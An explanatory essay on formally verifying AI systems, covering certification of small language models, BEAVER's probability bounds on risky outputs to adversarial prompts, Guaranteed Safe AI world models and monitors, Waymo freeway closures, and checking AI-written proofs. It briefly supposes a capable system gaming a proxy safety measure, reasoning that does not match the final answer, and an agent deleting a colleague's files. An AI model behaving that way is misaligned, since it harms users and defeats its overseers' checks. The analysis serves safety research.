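A trained network's weights define an exact function, so the claim that it has no mathematical model is literally false. Sifakis's point is narrower. In *Testing System Intelligence* (2023), he accepts that deriving a network's behaviour from its structure is "theoretically possible" but considers it infeasible in practice because the units are nonlinear and the networks are complex. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he still holds that developers can only test neural networks, because the networks lack explainability.

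That conclusion is too strong. Bound propagation uses a network's weights, but it doesn't require anyone to explain what a particular unit does. It has worked even on the large VGG-16 image classifier. Sifakis was once more hopeful too. In *Autonomics* (2019), he and his co-authors called the early results on verifying neural networks "very promising". His objection is better understood as a claim about scale, and language models are the hardest test of that claim.

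### What researchers have certified for language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. GPT-2, an older model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁵⁰ different responses of 32 tokens. The number of cases to check also grows with the size of the network.

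Some researchers apply the robustness contracts they use for images to text models. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers models of up to six layers and a compact model called TinyBERT. The contract requires the model's output to stay the same when the numbers representing one word change slightly. These models classify text rather than write it.

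In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) worked on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Their contract requires the most likely next token to stay the same when every number representing the prompt changes by up to 0.002. They certified 45 of 50 prompts when they compared that token with only the 20 most likely tokens, but 20 of 50 when they compared it with the whole vocabulary. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method estimates one error term by sampling and then doubles the estimate for safety. The contract is also very narrow, because a change of 0.002 is about 7 percent of the distance to the nearest different token, by the paper's calibration. The certificate therefore doesn't cover replacing even one word of the prompt with another.

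Another approach is to change the model until a proof becomes possible. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing one mechanism in a model of GPT-2's size with a short symbolic program, then proving properties of the result over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the original GPT-2.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reached much larger models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, by instead bounding the probability that a model's response to a fixed prompt passes an automatic test. The tool runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible first tokens, then keeps extending the most likely unfinished response. It tests each response once it is complete. If the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.60 and those that failed have 0.25, the remaining 0.15 is unresolved, so the true probability of passing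 must lie between 0.60 and 0.75.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if the responses that pass account for at least 90 percent of the probability, and risky if they account for less. The prompt in the example is risky because even the upper bound is below 0.90. If the bounds lie on both sides of 0.90, the prompt remains undecided. The team tried 300 prompts for each task, each combining a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the two tasks below, they limited responses to 32 tokens.

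| Model | Toxic text: safe / risky / undecided | Insecure code: safe / risky / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 / 54 / 104 | 54 / 103 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 / 281 / 18 | 59 / 117 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 / 262 / 38 | 19 / 120 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 74 / 93 / 133 | 57 / 97 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 / 279 / 20 | 25 / 155 / 120 |

These guarantees cover models of a useful size, and each took only about two minutes to compute. But "safe" here allows one bad response in ten, and each guarantee covers a single prompt. Longer responses quickly require too much computation, because the number of likely unfinished responses grows with length.

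Sampling can extend the results beyond individual prompts. In a third task, about leaking private email addresses, Wadhwa and colleagues concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the prompts in their collection were risky for every model. This is a statistical guarantee about the collection they sampled. It doesn't bound what attackers can achieve, because they choose their own prompts.

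Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but results from the same tool cast doubt on whether a developer can judge an answer by reading that reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where the reasoning contained a secure draft of some code. The final answer was still risky in 22 percent of these cases for one model and 49 percent for another. If He Jifeng's demand for explainable AI means that a model should describe its reasoning, meeting that demand would not make the answer trustworthy.

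### Rules that nobody can write down

In the toxicity task, a response fails if a separate neural network, Detoxify, gives it a score of at least 0.5. The bounds are exact, but they apply to Detoxify's scores, and nobody has proved that these match a person's judgment of toxicity. Sifakis argues that this gap is unavoidable for what he calls non-technical systems, whose inputs or outputs are language or sensory data and so need interpretation. In a technical system, such as a chess program, a formula defines which outputs are correct.

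Supporters of formal guarantees recognise the difficulty. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a formal version of the rule would need a detailed model of the world. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to find out what it believes. Developers could also use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure and still do harm.

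"Maintain fairness" fails for a different reason, because fairness has too many formal definitions. *Trustworthy AI*, a review article, lists several and points out that some are incompatible. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in another, and that a bank's model predicts perfectly who would. If the bank lends to exactly those people, it satisfies "equal odds", which requires the same error rates in both groups, but violates "demographic parity", which requires the same approval rates. To equalise approvals, the bank would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't, and its error rates would then differ between the groups. Either rule can go into a contract, but someone has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics.

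The best reply is to specify the system around the model, as with the payment limit that ordinary code enforces whatever the model outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) applies the idea to software built around language models. The proofs cover the conventional computations before and after the model, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, confirms them.

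In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel similarly advocate combining learned components with traditional engineering based on mathematical models. Sifakis may therefore disagree with He Jifeng less than the Shanghai remarks suggest, since the reports of He's support for formal methods don't specify which part of an AI system those methods should cover.

Such contracts work where a harmful action has to pass through a checkpoint that can detect it. Code can compare a payment's amount with a limit, but bad medical advice has no such number to check, and a filter for it is usually another learned system.

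### When a road is closed

Even a rule that is easy to write can depend on a word that is hard to connect to the world. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a California freeway, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. It acted after repeated incidents in work zones and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

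"Do not enter a closed road" is a simple rule. For every stretch of road s:

s is closed ⇒ the car does not enter s

The car can measure its own position fairly well. But cones, signs, a worker with a flag or a slow patrol car can all close a road, and the software has only camera images and other sensor data to go on. It therefore needs a learned component to recognise closures. The rule then follows from two separate statements:

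the software classifies s as closed ⇒ the car does not enter s

s is closed ⇒ the software classifies s as closed

Ordinary code can implement the upper statement, and He Jifeng's methods can prove it. The lower statement relates the world to a neural network's output. To prove it, someone would need an exact description of all the sensor data that a closed road can produce, and anyone with that description would have little need to train a network. Even with the upper statement proved, a car could still drive past cones it failed to recognise.

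The example also complicates Sifakis's distinction. He classes autonomous vehicles as technical systems, although they rely on the sensory data that he associates with non-technical ones. The distinction seems to apply within the car, between the network that interprets the images and the code that acts on its output.

Run-time checks offer a partial solution. In the design that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch, monitors check during the drive whether the assumptions behind the proof still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. A monitor might detect that the lane markings no longer match the map and slow the car without identifying why they differ. It will still miss a closure that produces normal readings on all its sensors, and if it is too sensitive, the car will keep braking unnecessarily on the freeway.

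Several independent sensors reduce the risk further. If a camera system and a laser-based system each miss one closure in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss the same closure only once in a million. But if one in ten of the camera's misses has a cause that also defeats the laser, such as an unusual layout of cones, the pair misses at least one closure in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse.

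Statistics can show how often the whole car fails, even without a formula for "closed". By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). This is strong evidence about injuries on the roads where the cars drove, but the cars could still perform poorly at closures, because closures make up a small part of all driving.

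For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis wants failure rates of around one in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that through road testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, while 270 million miles at an average of 30 miles an hour is only 9 million hours. Simulation can add hours, but Sifakis says nobody knows how simulated miles correspond to real ones. Engineers often test the hardest situations and assume that a system able to handle them will also handle easier ones. Sifakis says experiments show that this assumption fails for AI drivers, which can handle a complex intersection and then fail at a simpler one.

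### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to build quantitative guarantees out of three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In Hoare and He's terms, the proposal amounts to a large contract:

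world model ⊢ safety specification

The world model can allow a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, but the proof then has to cover the whole range. Suppose that in the model, pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and a car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 10 metres per second, the car needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop, and in that time a pedestrian can move up to 6 metres. The car is therefore safe if it brakes as soon as anyone comes within 6 metres of the 10-metre strip in front of it. But on a city street it would brake for almost everyone on the pavement, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover someone running at 6 metres per second.

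This trade-off affects the whole proposal. Allowing more behaviour in the world model makes the guarantee less likely to fail in practice but the system less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the risk of failure. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ten steps a second and ε at one in a million, that is about 96.5 percent for an hour of driving. Most departures from the model would not cause an accident, but a 3.5 percent chance per hour of losing the guarantee is far higher than Sifakis's figure of one in 100 million.

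Critics doubt that adequate world models are possible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules a prover would need better data about the initial conditions than anyone can collect. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point about biology, where scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept that as a substitute for making AI itself safe.

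Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to those who prefer testing, since they also assume that the future will resemble their tests. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because a verifier has to cover every action the system might take, while a dangerous system only needs to predict the consequences of one plan that works.

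The criticism applies most strongly to broad rules like "never harm humans", where almost any fact about the world could matter. It applies much less to another example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a machine that must refuse to log anyone in without the right credentials, because the facts that matter there are mostly about the machine's own hardware and software.

### Proving the output instead

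Verifying an AI system's output instead of the system itself avoids most of these difficulties, and it already works on a large scale. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. A conventional program checked every step, so nobody had to verify the agents' networks.

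Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the formal version accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, an AI system could prove it in one line, because no such n exists. The checker would accept that proof, even though it would not prove Fermat's theorem. A mathematician can rule out such mistakes by reading the statement and its definitions, which are much shorter than the proof.

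AI can also replace a network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, another talk, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example, and addition has an obvious specification. Such a tool might produce readable code for recognising pedestrians, but the developers would still have no formula to check it against.

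Translating software is a more practical case, because the old program can supply most of the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates a program from C to Rust, a language designed to prevent certain memory errors. The developer asks for a proof that the new program gives the same results as the old one for all permitted inputs, which would make the new program a refinement of the old one in He Jifeng's sense. If the old program calculates a tax wrongly, a faithful translation will do the same, so the developer also needs to decide which old behaviour to keep.

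A verified output is no evidence that the system behaved well while producing it. An agent could write a correct proof and also delete a colleague's files, so developers still need to restrict what an agent can do with the computers it uses.
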